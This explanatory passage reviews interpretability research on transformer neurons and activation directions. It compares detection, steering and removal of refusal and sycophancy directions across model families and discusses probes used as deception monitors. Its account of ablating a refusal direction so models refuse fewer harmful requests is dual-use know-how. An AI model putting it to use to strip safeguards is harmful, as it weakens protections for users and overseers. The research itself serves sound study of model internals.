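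For 32 such additions with triggers like "Norway" or "violin", 69 percent of the texts generated from the read vector mentioned the trigger, and 85 percent of those generated from the write vector contained a word from the output. The researchers used whichever sign of each vector worked better. For 16 additions with a three-digit code as the trigger, no text mentioned the code, but 21 percent contained a word from the output. Someone could therefore learn what an addition makes the model write without learning what triggers it.

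Neurons have the same two sides. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's contribution to the residual stream as its activation times one fixed vector:

contribution = a(x) w

The text x determines the activation a(x), while w is the same for every text. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judging only by what the prompts are about, the neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

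Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They present this as a reply to the view, supported by Bolukbasi and colleagues' result, that neurons are hard to interpret because their activating texts are so varied. Tigges and colleagues also treat a neuron's role in the computation as more important than the similarity of its activating texts. For a detector, however, the activating texts are still essential. "John" is a good summary of what neuron 2760 adds, but someone who read only that summary would not know that the neuron fires on text about cracking passwords.

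*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the directions a neuron detects with the one it writes, and finds that many neurons write something similar to what they detect. Others write in a direction unrelated to any they detect. A strong activation can also have little effect, because other neurons can cancel it. If one neuron adds 3 along some direction and others together subtract 3, later layers receive no net change along that direction. *RACE* (2026) discusses this kind of cancellation.

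*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on a feature's outputs usually captured its effects better than descriptions based on its top activating texts. The output-based descriptions were often only slightly worse at predicting what activates the feature. For one group of SAE features in Gemma-2, the gap was 3.5 points.

### Detecting, steering and removing

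A difference-in-means direction comes with no write vector. Researchers compute its score from the activations, and the later layers may make no use of that quantity. To test whether they do, researchers can remove the direction:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. After this edit, every text has a score of zero on v at that layer, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests after the edit, its refusals depended on something along v.

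In 2026, an independent researcher compared removal with detection and steering, using directions for refusal and sycophancy in four families of models. Steering worked in every case, and a larger push changed behaviour more. For detection, the researcher reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout, but also lists one of 0.49 for Mistral, which is no better than chance. Removal gave much less consistent results.

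| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference in means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Geometry can explain how a direction passes the first two tests and fails the third. Suppose the model uses a direction u, that u and v have a cosine of c, and that an activation has size z along u and nothing else. Its score on v is then cz, which still separates high values of z from low ones. Steering with v changes the component along u by c times the size of the push, so a larger push makes up for a small c. But removing v leaves this much along u:

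z(1 − c²)

With a cosine of 0.92, only 15 percent remains, compared with 71 percent at 0.54 and almost 99 percent at 0.12. A direction can therefore be good for detection and steering even if removing it leaves most of what the model uses.

The author's explanation is that a difference in means mixes the direction the model uses with directions for features that accompany the behaviour, such as formality or length. To reduce this mixing, the author found the direction of greatest variation within the two groups of texts, removed it and computed the difference in means again. In Gemma-2, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and removing the new one lowered refusals by 17 points. The cosine similarity was 0.12 in Mistral and at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3.

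The proposed rule uses this cosine to choose a direction, keeping the original if the cosine is at least 0.80. A direction whose removal worked existed in 17 of the 22 test cases. The rule found one in all 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. But the threshold was set on the same data, so the rule still needs to be tested on new behaviours and models.

The author argues that safety probes need a removal test because detection and steering don't establish that a model uses the direction. This is a good reason to run the test before relying on a direction to control behaviour. The test is less necessary for a monitor that only raises an alarm, because a by-product of deception could be a reliable sign of it even if no later layer used that by-product.

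Removing a direction also doesn't show what it detects. If removing an apology direction stops a model from apologising, either the word "sorry" or an admission of fault could have been what activated the direction. The removal might also have disrupted the model in some unrelated way, so the researcher should remove random directions for comparison, preferably ones along which the activations vary as much as they do along the apology direction.

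If nothing changes after removal, the model may still have been using the direction, because other parts of the model can perform the same function or restore the missing signal in later layers. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Switching them off one at a time could make each look irrelevant, just as masking only "sorry" or only "my fault" made each phrase look irrelevant to the either-cue detector. Removing several related directions together would test for this.
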